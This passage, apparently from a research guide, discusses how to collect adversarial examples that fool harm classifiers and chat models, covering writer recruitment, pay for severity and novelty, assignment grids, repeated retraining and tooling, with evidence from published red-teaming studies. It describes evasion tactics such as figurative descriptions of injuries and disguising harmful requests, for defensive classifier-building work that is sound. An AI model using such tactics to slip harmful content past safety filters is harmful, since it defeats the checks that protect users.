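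The new prompts were also harder, since they hid their purpose behind a professional context while the public ones were openly harmful. Geva and colleagues' method could separate the two explanations. If training on thirty of the new prompts greatly improved accuracy on the other 115, the classifier had probably lacked examples of the pattern, not the capacity to recognise it. A large improvement would still be weak evidence that the classifier could recognise other disguises, because all 145 prompts used the same general kind of framing.

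## Choosing and paying writers, and assigning what each must try

A project has to choose its writers, what to pay them for, and how much of the task to specify in the instructions. Bug bounties, crowdsourcing games and red-teaming exercises provide some evidence on each choice, but little of it comes from people writing text to fool a harm classifier.

### Many writers or a few skilled ones

Suppose a project needs 5,000 examples, training a new writer takes four hours, and a trained writer produces two examples an hour. With a cap of 100 examples per writer, the project needs 50 writers and 2,700 hours of paid time. With a cap of 20, it needs 250 writers and 3,500 hours. The lower cap adds about 30% to the paid time, but one person's favourite tactic can then fill at most 0.4% of the dataset instead of 2%. Writers also finish before a tactic becomes a habit.

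A low cap on examples per writer is much more expensive when each writer needs long training. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes the four-round hate speech project on Dynabench, which recruited only 20 writers because each needed extensive training and the researchers had to protect the welfare of people working with hateful material. With so few writers, the second-round classifier did well on a test set that included every writer, but substantially worse on writers whose work it had not seen. The researchers therefore took about half of each test set from writers who contributed nothing to the training data.

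A cap on each writer's total also stops inventive writers as well as repetitive ones. Limiting each writer to, say, 15 examples of any one tactic would avoid this, but somebody would have to tag each submission by tactic as it arrived. No experiment appears to have compared capped with uncapped collection, so the case for either kind of cap rests on the evidence that writers repeat themselves.

Software companies face a similar choice when they run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied the rewards that 35 public bounty programs paid through the website HackerOne. On its fitted curve, a program with ten times as many researchers had 12.6 times as many rewarded discoveries. But individual researchers soon ran out of discoveries. Within one program, a researcher's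 tenth discovery was about 70 times rarer than a first, and rewards did not rise fast enough to compensate.

Maillart and colleagues suggest that each researcher has a particular set of skills and ways of thinking, and struggles to find more flaws once these are exhausted. They advise programs to spend money on recruiting new participants rather than on keeping those who have done well. This advice may well apply to writers, but the study counted discoveries and did not compare the kinds of flaw that newcomers and veterans found. Researchers may also have left because a new program offered easier money, and in the data new programs did draw reports away from old ones. A popular website probably has both more researchers and more flaws, which could explain part of the link between the two.

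Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, compared the types of flaw found in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, using more than 31,000 reports. Outside researchers, the browsers' own teams and real attackers found significantly different types. Only about 9% of flaws in the public versions had a second, independent finder, although 1,297 outsiders had reported flaws in Chromium and 413 in Firefox. The overlap would have been larger if developers had not fixed most flaws within a few months. Overlap would probably also be larger among people who write adversarial examples, because a tactic is much broader than a single software flaw.

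These results come from comparing outsiders with insiders, so they don't show whether newcomers differ from veterans. They do support recruiting both people who know how the classifier works and people who have only seen its scores. But the outsiders' discoveries differed from the flaws that attackers exploited. A more varied group of writers can likewise add tactics without bringing the dataset closer to the mix of tactics in real use.

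There is less evidence on which backgrounds writers should have. Panos Ipeirotis, a data scientist at New York University, told the NYU Center for Data Science about a system for detecting financial misconduct. For that system, financial analysts invented cases of misconduct that nobody had caught yet. For an injury filter, a nurse might think of injuries that leave no blood, and an insurance assessor might describe them in the flat language of an accident report.

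*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared red-teamers at Google DeepMind who belonged to the demographic group their attack concerned with those who did not. Members made about half of the attacks. Their attacks broke the targeted rule 26% of the time, compared with 29% for non-members, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study did not compare the two groups' tactics, which may still have differed.

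When a project recruits its writers also matters. In the bounty programs, discoveries surged soon after launch and then declined. On the fitted curve, the tenth week brought about 40% as many as the first. A project that recruits everyone at the start has no newcomers left when its writers run out of ideas. Projects can instead hold some writers back until the first group has almost stopped adding tactics, and keep a few others solely for the test set.

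### Paying for severity

A flat payment for each accepted example favours repetition. One alternative is to pay more for worse mistakes. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a game that did this, in which workers on Mechanical Turk looked for web pages that a classifier would get wrong. One classifier detected hate speech and another adult content, so that advertisers could keep their ads away from both. Workers earned 1 cent for every five pages they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier misjudged.

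The first versions of the game did not work well. Workers sometimes waited hours for human judges to confirm a success, so they could not tell how they were doing. The researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, but workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that it had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some workers sent in random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them.

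The researchers then made each type of error a separate task and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. A worker earned the full 50 cents for a hateful page if the classifier was almost certain it was harmless, and proportionally less if the classifier was only 75% confident.

Under these rules, 27% of the submitted pages fooled the hate speech classifier and just over 25% fooled the adult-content classifier. The usual method, checking a random sample of pages spread evenly over the range of scores, found errors in 9% and 16% of pages, respectively. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had rated the page harmless with 100% confidence.

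Attenberg and colleagues also trained new models on the pages that had fooled the classifiers. These models separated the harmful pages from the harmless ones fairly well, and the researchers concluded that the workers had found systematic weaknesses instead of isolated oddities. But the models would also have done well if workers had found only a few kinds of page and submitted many of each, and the game paid as much for the tenth page of a kind as for the first. No comparison group received a flat bonus, so the results don't show how much the scaled bonus contributed.

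The same rule would be risky for people who write their own text, because they could lower the score by making the harm vague, as Redwood's writers did. Workers in the game had to find existing pages, so they could choose borderline ones but not soften them. A writer's bonus for severity should therefore depend on how labellers rate the harm, not on how low the score is.

### Paying for novelty

A fixed reward can narrow a search even when a program does the searching. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) examined an automatic method from *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) that picks inputs for a person to check. The method counted every confident mistake as equally valuable. The easiest way to find another was to look near the previous one, and on one set of images most of its discoveries were striped cats near a cage.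 A program doesn't form habits or get tired, so the reward alone was enough to cause this repetition.

Bansal and Weld proposed a reward that shrinks when a new mistake resembles earlier ones:

total reward = sum, over all test inputs x, of c(x) × s(x)

Here c(x) is the classifier's confidence in its answer on x, and s(x) is the similarity between x and the most similar mistake found so far. Suppose a classifier has two blind spots with ten inputs in each and is fully confident about all of them. Let similarity be 0.9 between inputs in the same blind spot and 0 between inputs in different ones. Finding the first mistake adds 9.1 to the total: 1 for the mistake itself and 0.9 for each of the other nine inputs in its blind spot. Finding a second mistake in the same blind spot adds only 0.1, but finding one in the other blind spot adds another 9.1.

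This reward is close to what a developer would like to pay for, but Bansal and Weld tested it only on automatic searches. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) argues that the reward is flawed, because a simple search through the classifier's least certain predictions performed better under it than expected.

With paid writers, the main difficulty is measuring similarity, because writers can learn what the measure responds to. Suppose a writer has already submitted a man who looks down at the wine-colored wetness on his shirt. The writer then moves the scene to a spaceship, replaces the man with a female pilot, and gives her gloves the shine of fresh cherries. Hardly any words match, so a program that compares wording awards a large bonus for the same tactic. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* reports that the 2015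 version of *Beat the Machine* valued confident mistakes from diverse web addresses. If so, it had a similar weakness, because a worker could find the same kind of page on another site.

People are better judges of novelty, if the project gives them a clear test. A writer who claims the bonus could explain in one sentence why the text fools the classifier, without mentioning any character, place or object. The explanation for both the shirt and the gloves would then be "describes blood by its colour", which the reviewer can see is already on the list of tactics. Writers may still try to split one tactic into several, for example by claiming that fruit colours and gemstone colours are different discoveries, so the project needs to decide how finely it divides tactics before it offers the bonus.

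The bonus also has to cover failed searches. In the earlier payment example, a writer who spent an hour searching gave up six ordinary payments. If one search in three succeeds, the bonus has to exceed 18 ordinary payments for searching to be worthwhile on average.

A project could instead pay a writer less for reusing a tactic, for example half the usual rate after the first ten examples that use it. In the same example, this would make searching for a new tactic worthwhile whenever more than two hours remain, if the search is sure to succeed. A stricter scheme would reduce the payment according to how often all the writers have used a tactic. The project would then have to tell writers which tactics were already common, so that the scheme was fair, but the list might steer them back towards those tactics.

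Maillart and colleagues describe another rule, which an earlier researcher proposed for software flaws. The reward starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports a flaw, and only the first person to report it gets paid. If the project applied this rule to tactics, it would not have to guess the right bonus, because the reward would rise until a search was worth somebody's time. Writers might hold back a discovery while the reward grew, but they would risk someone else reporting it first.

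These rules have barely been tested with people who attack language models. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet applied such changing incentives to human red-teaming of generative AI. Their project paid people for their time, at or above the local living wage, so that they had no reason to rush. Hourly pay lets writers search for new attacks without losing money, but it doesn't reward them for doing so, so the instructions have to direct the search.

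### A grid of assignments

In the *STAR* project, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chat model, and a program wrote the instructions for each one. It filled the blanks in a template with random values, a method that the researchers call parameterised instructions. The template had up to five parts:

- a rule from the company's content policy that the writer should get the model to break
- a low, medium or high level of adversariality, meaning how hard to push
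- a use case to imitate, such as searching for information or looking for entertainment
- a topic, which the writer chose before starting
- a demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes

Under one set of instructions, the writer had to get the model to give access to something physically dangerous while pretending to want an explanation of something. The writer was to be highly adversarial, and to beg, threaten or trick the model if necessary. The template did not prescribe a tactic, so two people with identical instructions could use different tricks, and one person could reuse the same trick under many different instructions.

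A project that wants varied tactics can put them in the grid. The following assignments are for an injury filter, and every injury must be serious enough to need treatment:

| Injury | How the reader learns of it | Who is hurt | Kind of story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | Stated outright | The narrator | Romance |
| Poisoning | A condition set up earlier in the text | A stranger | Detective story |
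| Broken bone | A later consequence | An animal | War story |
| Cut | Figurative description | A friend | School comedy |
| Near-drowning | A remark in dialogue | A stranger | Romance |
| Crushing | Stated outright | An animal | Detective story |
| Writer's choice | Writer's choice | Writer's choice | Writer's choice |

The assignments that require the writer to state an injury plainly rule out hints and metaphors. To fool the classifier, the writer has to change the text around the injury, as Redwood's researcher did in the scene with the exploding heart.

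The six injuries, five ways of revealing them, four victims and four kinds of story in this table make 480 combinations. If writers complete each combination once, the project gets 80 examples of each injury, 96 of each way of revealing it, and 120 for each victim and each kind of story. That may be enough to compare burns with cuts, but one example per combination reveals little about burnt narrators in romances. Weidinger and colleagues point out that reliable results for every combination of two parameters require a sample that grows with the number of combinations. They also found that people can keep only so many requirements in mind, so they used at most five parameters.

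Some combinations will be very hard to write. If a writer works on one for an hour without success, the project should record the attempt and let the writer move on. The failure may mean the classifier handles that combination well, and a writer forced to submit something would probably produce a strained or borderline text.

### Whether the STAR instructions widened coverage

Weidinger and colleagues wanted comprehensive and even coverage of the risks they targeted. They compared up to 4,000 of their conversations with similar numbers from Anthropic's collection, from the DEF CON event, and from ordinary users who had flagged a model's behaviour. They mapped all the conversations by their embeddings, sorted them into twenty clusters, and judged coverage largely by looking at the map. In the main text, they describe the clustering of their own data as low compared with the other red-teaming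 collections, but in a caption they describe it as similar.

They also published the number of conversations in each cluster, which allows a more exact comparison. The effective number of clusters uses the same formula as the effective number of tactics.

| Source | Share in its two largest clusters | Effective number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| *STAR* | 42% | 7.4 |
| Anthropic | 37% | 8.3 |
| DEF CON | 30% | 10.3 |
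| Conversations flagged by users | 44% | 7.3 |

By this measure, the *STAR* conversations were slightly more concentrated than those from the two exercises with more open instructions. Their two largest clusters were about gender bias and racism, so the instructions shifted the concentration to the topics they emphasised. Within those topics, the instructions spread attacks fairly evenly across races and genders, as intended, except for a few groups for which the researchers could not recruit enough people.

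This comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions because the exercises had different aims, people and target models. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they used existing datasets instead of running a controlled experiment. The clusters also represent subjects, so we can learn almost nothing about tactics from the counts.

None of the red-teaming collections resembled the conversations that users had flagged. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations, but only 1.3% of the *STAR* conversations and even less of the other two collections. Writers can evenly fill a grid built from a content policy and still miss the most common kind of failure in actual use.

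### How the wording of instructions affects success

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automatic attackers. Instructions ranged in length from a single line to several hundred words, and in content from a general request to make a model misbehave to a detailed list of harms. Some reports did not describe their instructions.

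The researchers then ran simulations to test how much such differences matter. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people, and had a language model rewrite each for three areas of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, for example, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making a particular poison. The same model followed each of the 45 versions to produce 100 attacks, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 simulated attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

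| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly, in more detail, very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Without examples, with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm, with a definition | 18.7%, 15.1% |

For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best.

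Feffer and colleagues experimentally assigned only the area of harm and the level of detail. The other features came with the original instructions, so comparing texts with and without examples means comparing a few organisations' instructions, which also differed in other ways. The researchers found the same main patterns with a more capable model as the attacker, but this does not separate the effect of examples from those other differences.

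The results are only weak evidence about how to instruct human writers. The attackers were AI systems, and the researchers suspect that definitions lowered success partly by triggering refusals, whereas a paid writer who has accepted the task is unlikely to refuse. The study also measured the share of attacks that worked, which an attacker can raise by repeating its best attack. Examples in the instructions might raise people's fooling rate too, but people readily copy samples, so a higher rate would be a poor reason to include examples when the goal is variety.

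The study gives stronger support for reporting the instructions along with the examples. Anyone judging a dataset needs both, because if the instructions never mention a type of harm, finding no examples of it is weak evidence that the model is safe in that respect.

### Open and prescriptive instructions

Open instructions can leave large gaps because they depend on what writers happen to think of. Anthropic's workers, for example, had few restrictions and never tried role-play. Prescriptive instructions can also leave large gaps, because they depend on what the designers thought of beforehand. A list written at the start of the injury project might well have missed the best tactics, because Surge AI's writers discovered logical misdirection only after more obvious ideas, such as euphemisms, had failed.

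In the first round of the hate speech project, Vidgen and colleagues asked writers to use their own creativity and exploit any weakness they noticed. In the second, they assigned "pivots", which were 10 ways of writing hateful text and 12 ways of writing harmless text that earlier research suggested would fool a classifier.

Some writers produced unrealistic entries to satisfy their pivots. Others used templates, keeping a sentence and changing only the group it insulted. Writers told the researchers that templates let them exploit a weakness as often as possible and cover many different groups. Trying to cover more groups had encouraged repetition, because swapping names is the easiest way to fill a list. The researchers banned templates and put more emphasis on realism. A grid for an injury filter needs a similar rule, or a writer may fill every row with the same sentence, changing only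 the victim.

For the third round, the researchers had writers find real hateful content online and adapt it, making at least one substantial change. The entries therefore depended less on the writers' or designers' imagination. The share of hateful entries that were implicit or subtle rose from 15% to 24%. Agreement among the people checking the labels fell from 0.82 to 0.55 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers noted that subtle hate tends to cause more disagreement. The target model also changed between rounds, so the new instructions may not account for the whole shift.

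The classifier's accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for hate speech classifiers, rose from 60% after the first round to 95% after the last. But no group of writers worked without instructions, and the classifier had more training data each round, so the improvement can't be credited to the instructions.

Assignments can also be based on how the classifier behaves. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* derives simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then gives each crowdworker a rule to challenge. For an injury filter, a rule might be that a sentence with no weapon and no body part is almost always harmless. The writer would look for a sentence that describes an injury but mentions neither, such as "she drank the bleach". This can reveal weaknesses that no designer had listed, although a short rule can describe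 only part of how a large classifier behaves.

Prescriptive instructions suit a project that already knows which gaps it needs to fill, or that wants to compare the classifier's performance on different kinds of harm, since open collection may yield too few examples of some. Open instructions are better early on, when nobody knows which tactics work, and with experts. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that experts may do better treating the parameters as starting points, because strict requirements can keep them from using what they know.

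Most projects need some of each, and no study has established the best proportion. A developer could start by reserving a quarter of the writers' paid time for free exploration, as in the last row of the injury grid. The developer should pay by the hour for this time, because paying per example would push writers back to tactics that already work. Writers who have not yet seen the grid should explore first, so that its categories do not shape their ideas.

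The developer can also use the free attempts to check whether the grid is missing tactics. If 9 of 60 successful free attempts use tactics outside the grid, the developer can add those tactics to the next round's assignments and spend more time on exploration. If none of the 60 does, and the successes come from many different writers, missing tactics probably account for less than about 5% of what such writers would find. The developer can then move some exploration time to combinations in the grid that still have few examples.

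## Retraining the target model while writers are still working

A grid of assignments covers only the ways of writing somebody has already thought of. Retraining the target model can push writers towards new tactics without anyone listing them, because writers no longer gain anything from a tactic the classifier has learned to catch.

Retraining the classifier widens coverage only if it learns the tactic and the writers respond with a different one. If it learns only certain words, writers can change those words and keep using the same tactic.

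### How to run a round

Once other people have confirmed the labels in a batch, the developer sets part of it aside for testing and retrains the classifier on the rest, together with the ordinary data and all earlier batches. Before giving the new version to the writers, the developer tests it on the reserved examples from every round and on ordinary harmless texts.

To check the labels, Wallace and colleagues had three people label each example without seeing the writer's label. If the three disagreed, two more people labelled it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed.

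A small new batch can have little effect when the existing dataset is large. The hate speech project on Dynabench started with 468,928 entries and added only 11,157 in its first round. Vidgen and colleagues therefore counted each first-round entry five times when they trained the next model, and each second-round entry a hundred times when they trained the one after that. They chose these weights by testing several on held-out entries. The weighting improved the third model's F1 score on new entries by about two points.

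Retraining can also stop old tactics from working simply by raising the classifier's scores for all texts, including harmless ones. The second model in the hate speech project caught 91% of the hateful cases in HateCheck but passed only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the first model had. The developer can correct for this by resetting the threshold after each retraining to keep the false positive rate on ordinary text the same.

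How often to retrain depends on how quickly writers produce examples of their favourite tactic and how many the classifier needs to learn it. Suppose writers produce 250 confirmed examples a day, 150 of them use one tactic, and the classifier needs about 100 to learn it. If the developer waits ten days to retrain, writers will have produced 1,500 examples of that tactic, about 1,400 more than necessary. If the developer retrains daily, they will have produced only 150. Retraining every hour would be too often, because each batch would contain too few examples for the classifier to learn the tactic.

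Checking labels takes time too, although Wallace and colleagues completed each round of 550 examples in about a day. Dinan and colleagues used rounds of 1,000, and the hate speech project used rounds of about 10,000. No study appears to have compared batch sizes while keeping the total number of examples the same. A developer who tags examples by tactic as they arrive could retrain whenever one tactic reaches a set number of examples, instead of waiting for a fixed-size batch.

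### Twenty rounds with and without retraining

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how years of adversarial collection would affect a large dataset. They could not afford to run such a project, so they limited the task of natural language inference to ten passages from old books, on which a model could improve quickly. The passages included descriptions of Michael Faraday's childhood, experiments with yellow fever, and a badly made squirrel cage. Crowdworkers wrote statements that either followed from a passage or did not.

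Three separate groups of between 104 and 121 writers each produced 20 rounds of 550 statements. The first group had no target model, the second tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all of that group's confirmed statements. Writers in the second and third groups saw the model's answer after each statement and earned a bonus if they had fooled it and the labellers agreed with them. The researchers kept the failed attempts as training data.

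In the last round, one writer working without a model wrote that old telephones have sheepskin over a cup or cylinder, which almost repeats the passage. A writer facing the retrained model fooled it with "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." This is true because Michael Faraday's father was the third of ten children, but the passage never mentions uncles or aunts.

The researchers trained copies of the same starting model on each group's data and tested them on nearly 1,000 new statements that specialists had written about the ten passages without a model to fool. For the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. Its advantage then disappeared, because accuracy levelled off with the ordinary data but kept rising with the adversarial data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data answered 84.4% correctly. It made 26% fewer errors than the model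 trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy must therefore have been about 79%. The model trained on the second group's data scored in between. People answered 93.2% correctly.

A project that stopped after three rounds, as several have, would have concluded that ordinary data was better.

The collected statements give some evidence about variety. For these comparisons, the researchers reduced all three datasets to the same number of statements.

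| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the statement | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

The first two rows favour the retrained model, but its writers also wrote longer statements. Their dataset had about 20% more words than the ordinary one but only about 10% more distinct word pairs, so length alone could explain the increase. Length could also explain the smaller gain with the fixed model.

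The similarity score is more informative. For each statement, the researchers found the other statement that shared the most words and phrases with it, then averaged the overlap. By this measure, writers facing the fixed model repeated themselves slightly more than writers with no model, and only those facing the retrained model repeated themselves less. We would expect this if people reuse what works until it stops working. The improvement over ordinary data was small, at 1.7 points.

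None of these measures counts tactics. The third group may have found many new kinds of inference or expressed a few difficult kinds in more varied words. Wallace and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could tag samples from the first and last rounds to find out which.

Having any target model may matter more than retraining it, at least for some features of the text. In the messages that Dinan and colleagues collected, most of the drop in profanity came before any retraining. A word from a list of profanities appeared in 18.2% of the free messages, 2.6% of those from the first adversarial round and 1.2% of those from the third. Use of the word "not" kept rising after retraining began, with the word appearing in 2.8%, 5.8% and 9.8% of the same three groups.

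The twenty-round study has several limits as evidence for a harm filter:

- Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value, because accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off.
- All the training and test statements concerned the same ten passages, and three of the researchers wrote about two-thirds of the test.
- On two outside test sets, the three final models and the starting model all had similar accuracy.
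- The gain was smaller for a newer model, ALBERT. It scored 83.1% after training on ordinary data and 85.8% after training on the third group's data, which is 16% fewer errors.

### The injury project's proposal and later tests

The injury project retrained its classifier only once while writers were attacking it with the word-replacement tool. Redwood's researchers later proposed retraining on many small batches, both to push writers off their simple tactics and to remove telltale signs of an attack. The classifier would have begun to catch anything recognisable as an attack, so writers would have had to produce examples that looked like ordinary stories.

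The study by Wallace and colleagues slightly supports the idea that retraining makes writers repeat themselves less, but not the idea that it removes telltale signs. The last row of the table measures one kind of telltale sign, because a model that has not seen the passage should not be able to predict whether a statement follows from it. Writing against a model made these signs less useful, but retraining that model did not reduce their usefulness further. But these signs reveal an example's label, while Redwood's researchers were mainly concerned about signs of its origin.

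Small batches might also have failed because Redwood's classifier was too small to learn much from the attacks. If a classifier cannot learn a tactic, retraining it more often will not stop writers from using that tactic. Before planning twenty rounds, a developer can train the classifier on a hundred examples of one tactic and test it on other examples of the same tactic.

No published study appears to have tested the proposal with people attacking a harm filter. The closest later tests used programs to attack chat models. In *Active Attacks* (2025), Yun, St-Charles and colleagues trained one language model to write prompts that would make another produce harmful replies. The attacking model tended to settle on a few easy subjects. For example, it produced three versions of a request to find out where somebody lived. The researchers therefore retrained the target at intervals to refuse the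 prompts found so far, and restarted the attacking model from scratch each time.

To compare the two methods, the researchers trained one copy of the target model on each method's prompts, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. The new method succeeded in 31.28% of its attacks on the copy trained with the old method's prompts, while the old method succeeded in only 0.07% of its attacks on the other copy. The variety of prompts increased for about five rounds and then levelled off. Retraining added less than 6% to the computing time.

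Yun and colleagues measured variety by subject, so their results do not show whether the attacker program found new tactics. Restarting the program also resembles replacing every writer after each round, and the main comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of retraining. The comparison does suggest that a developer who can afford some new writers should bring them in just after a retraining, when the established writers' experience is least useful.

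*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* counts the tactics used by attacking programs. The program that attacked a fixed target used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the target learned alongside the attacker, the five most common tactics had shares of 29.8%, 27.6%, 24.4%, 10.7% and 6.7%. The effective number of tactics, calculated with the sum-of-squares formula, rose from about 1.3 to 4.2.

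The total number of tactics may not have risen. Those five accounted for more than 99% of the attacks against the changing target. Against the fixed target, the attacks that did not use the favourite tactic were spread over two others and a long tail of rarer ones. Each sample had only about 250 attacks, too few to tell whether the total changed. Retraining clearly stopped one tactic from dominating, which makes a dataset less repetitive, but the dataset may not cover more tactics.

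### What can go wrong over many rounds

A retrained classifier may learn a word instead of a tactic. If it learns that "wine-colored" signals an injury, a writer can switch to "claret-colored" and fool it again. Twenty rounds of this would add twenty colour words but no new tactics. Two signs of this problem are that writers succeed again within minutes of each retraining and that taggers find nothing new in the latest batch. Before redeploying the classifier, the developer can ask someone to rewrite ten of the examples it now catches, using the same tactic but different words. If most of the rewrites get through, the classifier needs more varied examples of that tactic.

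Retraining may also bring back old weaknesses. In the hate speech project, the first model scored 66.1 on the third round's test entries and the second scored 62.9, despite having more training data. Similarly, every offensive message in Dinan and colleagues' third round had fooled the classifier from the second retraining, but the classifier from the first retraining caught some of them. This is only weak evidence of forgetting, because any two classifiers make somewhat different mistakes.

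In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) explain mathematically why forgetting is hard to avoid. They assume that writers find every kind of mistake a classifier makes, and that each new classifier has an error rate of at most ε on an equal mixture of the original data and all the mistakes found so far. The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of all inputs. Its mistakes make up half of the second classifier's data, so the second is wrong on at most 2ε of them. The two are therefore wrong together on at most 2ε² of inputs. Similar limits apply to the other pairs among the first three classifiers, and adding them up gives a limit of 11ε² on the error rate of a majority vote of the three, or 0.11% if ε is 1%.

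The theory does not guarantee further improvement beyond three rounds, because each old batch becomes a smaller part of the mixture. With 20 equal batches, a classifier could be right on 95% of the data and still be wrong about every example in one batch. Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on existing image and language datasets, and errors stopped falling well before they reached zero.

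Projects need not stop after three rounds, because the theory concerns the worst case and ignores the benefit of more data, and Wallace and colleagues saw gains long after the third round. But the theory is a good reason to report results separately for each earlier round, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack found into an automatic test that each new release must pass. For a retrained classifier, those tests should use examples kept out of its training data, because it may have memorised the examples it was trained on.

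After their first round, Dinan and colleagues counted a message as a success only if it fooled both the original classifier and the latest one. Under that rule, writers get no credit for finding a weakness that the original classifier did not have, so the project never collects examples of it. Accepting any message that fools the latest classifier avoids this problem.

Label errors make up a larger share of successful submissions as the classifier improves. Suppose that in every 1,000 submissions, labellers wrongly confirm 20 harmless texts as harmful, and the classifier correctly passes all 20 as harmless, so they count as successes. Those 20 errors are 5% of the successes in a first round with 400 successes, and half of them in a later round with only 40. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which mislabelled or ambiguous examples become a substantial share of the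 data. Growing disagreement among labellers is a warning sign. Wallace and colleagues discarded about 37% of the statements written against the retrained model, compared with 30% of those written with no model. The developer can have experts relabel a sample of each round's successes and stop training on the new batches if too many labels are wrong.

Writers may give up as the task gets harder. In the hate speech project, 54.7% of entries fooled the model in the first round, 34.3% in the second, and about 28% in each of the last two. The first drop may be partly because about half the entries in later rounds were small edits that writers made without seeing the model's response. Kiela and colleagues expect the cost of each example to rise as models improve. Creating and checking an Adversarial NLI example already cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets.

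A falling fooling rate can therefore mean that the classifier has improved, that the best writers have left, or that those who remain have stopped trying. The developer can tell these apart by recording how many attempts each writer makes per hour and by giving the same version of the classifier to a few new writers. If the new writers succeed much more often, the classifier has improved less than the fooling rate suggests. Raising the payment per success as the rate falls, or paying by the hour, gives writers a reason to stay.

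Finally, examples may become stranger without becoming more varied. In the twenty-round study, sentences grew more complex over time in only the third of the three groups. This is harmless if real inputs are complex too, but a filter trained on contorted prose may get worse at judging ordinary prose. In Dinan and colleagues' study, the F1 score on ordinary Wikipedia comments fell with each round of retraining, from 83.3 to 81.3, 78.9 and then 78.0. A developer who sees such a decline can add more ordinary data or have writers start from real text. In a Dynabench project on classifying the sentiment of reviews, writers who edited real sentences produced more linguistically varied examples than those who wrote from scratch.

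## Software tools and language models that suggest or write examples

When writers edit real sentences, some of the variety comes from the people who wrote the originals. Software can also supply starting points, by listing things to try or drafting an example for the writer to edit, or it can write whole attacks by itself. Such tools usually produce more examples per hour, but a developer who wants wider coverage needs to know whether the extra examples use new tactics. Few studies measure this directly, though several measure something similar.

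### Lists of what to try

CheckList, a testing method borrowed from software engineering, gives people a list of abilities a language model should have, such as handling negation or the order of events. It also has templates that turn one test sentence into hundreds by swapping names and adjectives. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), the paper that introduced CheckList, describes an experiment in which eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours looking for errors in a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. A third worked unaided, a third had only the list, and a third had both the list and the templates.

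| Average per person | Unaided | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Errors worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list more than doubled the number of abilities that people tested. The templates barely changed that number, but they gave each test forty times as many cases. The researchers counted abilities using the same list they had handed out, which explains part of its advantage. But people who had the list also found more than twice as many errors worth investigating, and they wrote some tests the researchers hadn't thought of. The extra cases had some value too, because several people without templates tested the right ability, such as negation, but missed the error because they tried too few sentences.

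Somebody has to write a list like this before anyone can use it. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, had a language model write it instead. The user of their tool, WEAVER, types in a starting concept such as "online toxicity". The program asks the model 25 kinds of question about the concept, such as what types of it exist and what motivates it, and then asks the same questions about the answers. This produces far more concepts than anyone wants to read, so WEAVER initially shows a set of ten, chosen to make this total as large as possible:

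total = distances between the chosen concepts + α × relevance of the chosen concepts

The distances come from embeddings, and α sets how much relevance counts. Ten near-synonyms would have a low total even if each were highly relevant.

Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT could identify a statement's stance on feminism or climate change. Each spent half an hour on one topic with WEAVER and half an hour on the other without it. With WEAVER, they identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these concepts fell into 47.7% more clusters. Without it, they increasingly returned to clusters they had already visited.

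Students found about 11 failures per session with or without WEAVER. Yang and colleagues expect that in longer sessions the students without it would run out of concepts and find fewer failures than those with it, but they did not test this. WEAVER also affected which topics students explored. Those who used it explored violence more often and hardly ever considered science and engineering, which came up more often among students working without it.

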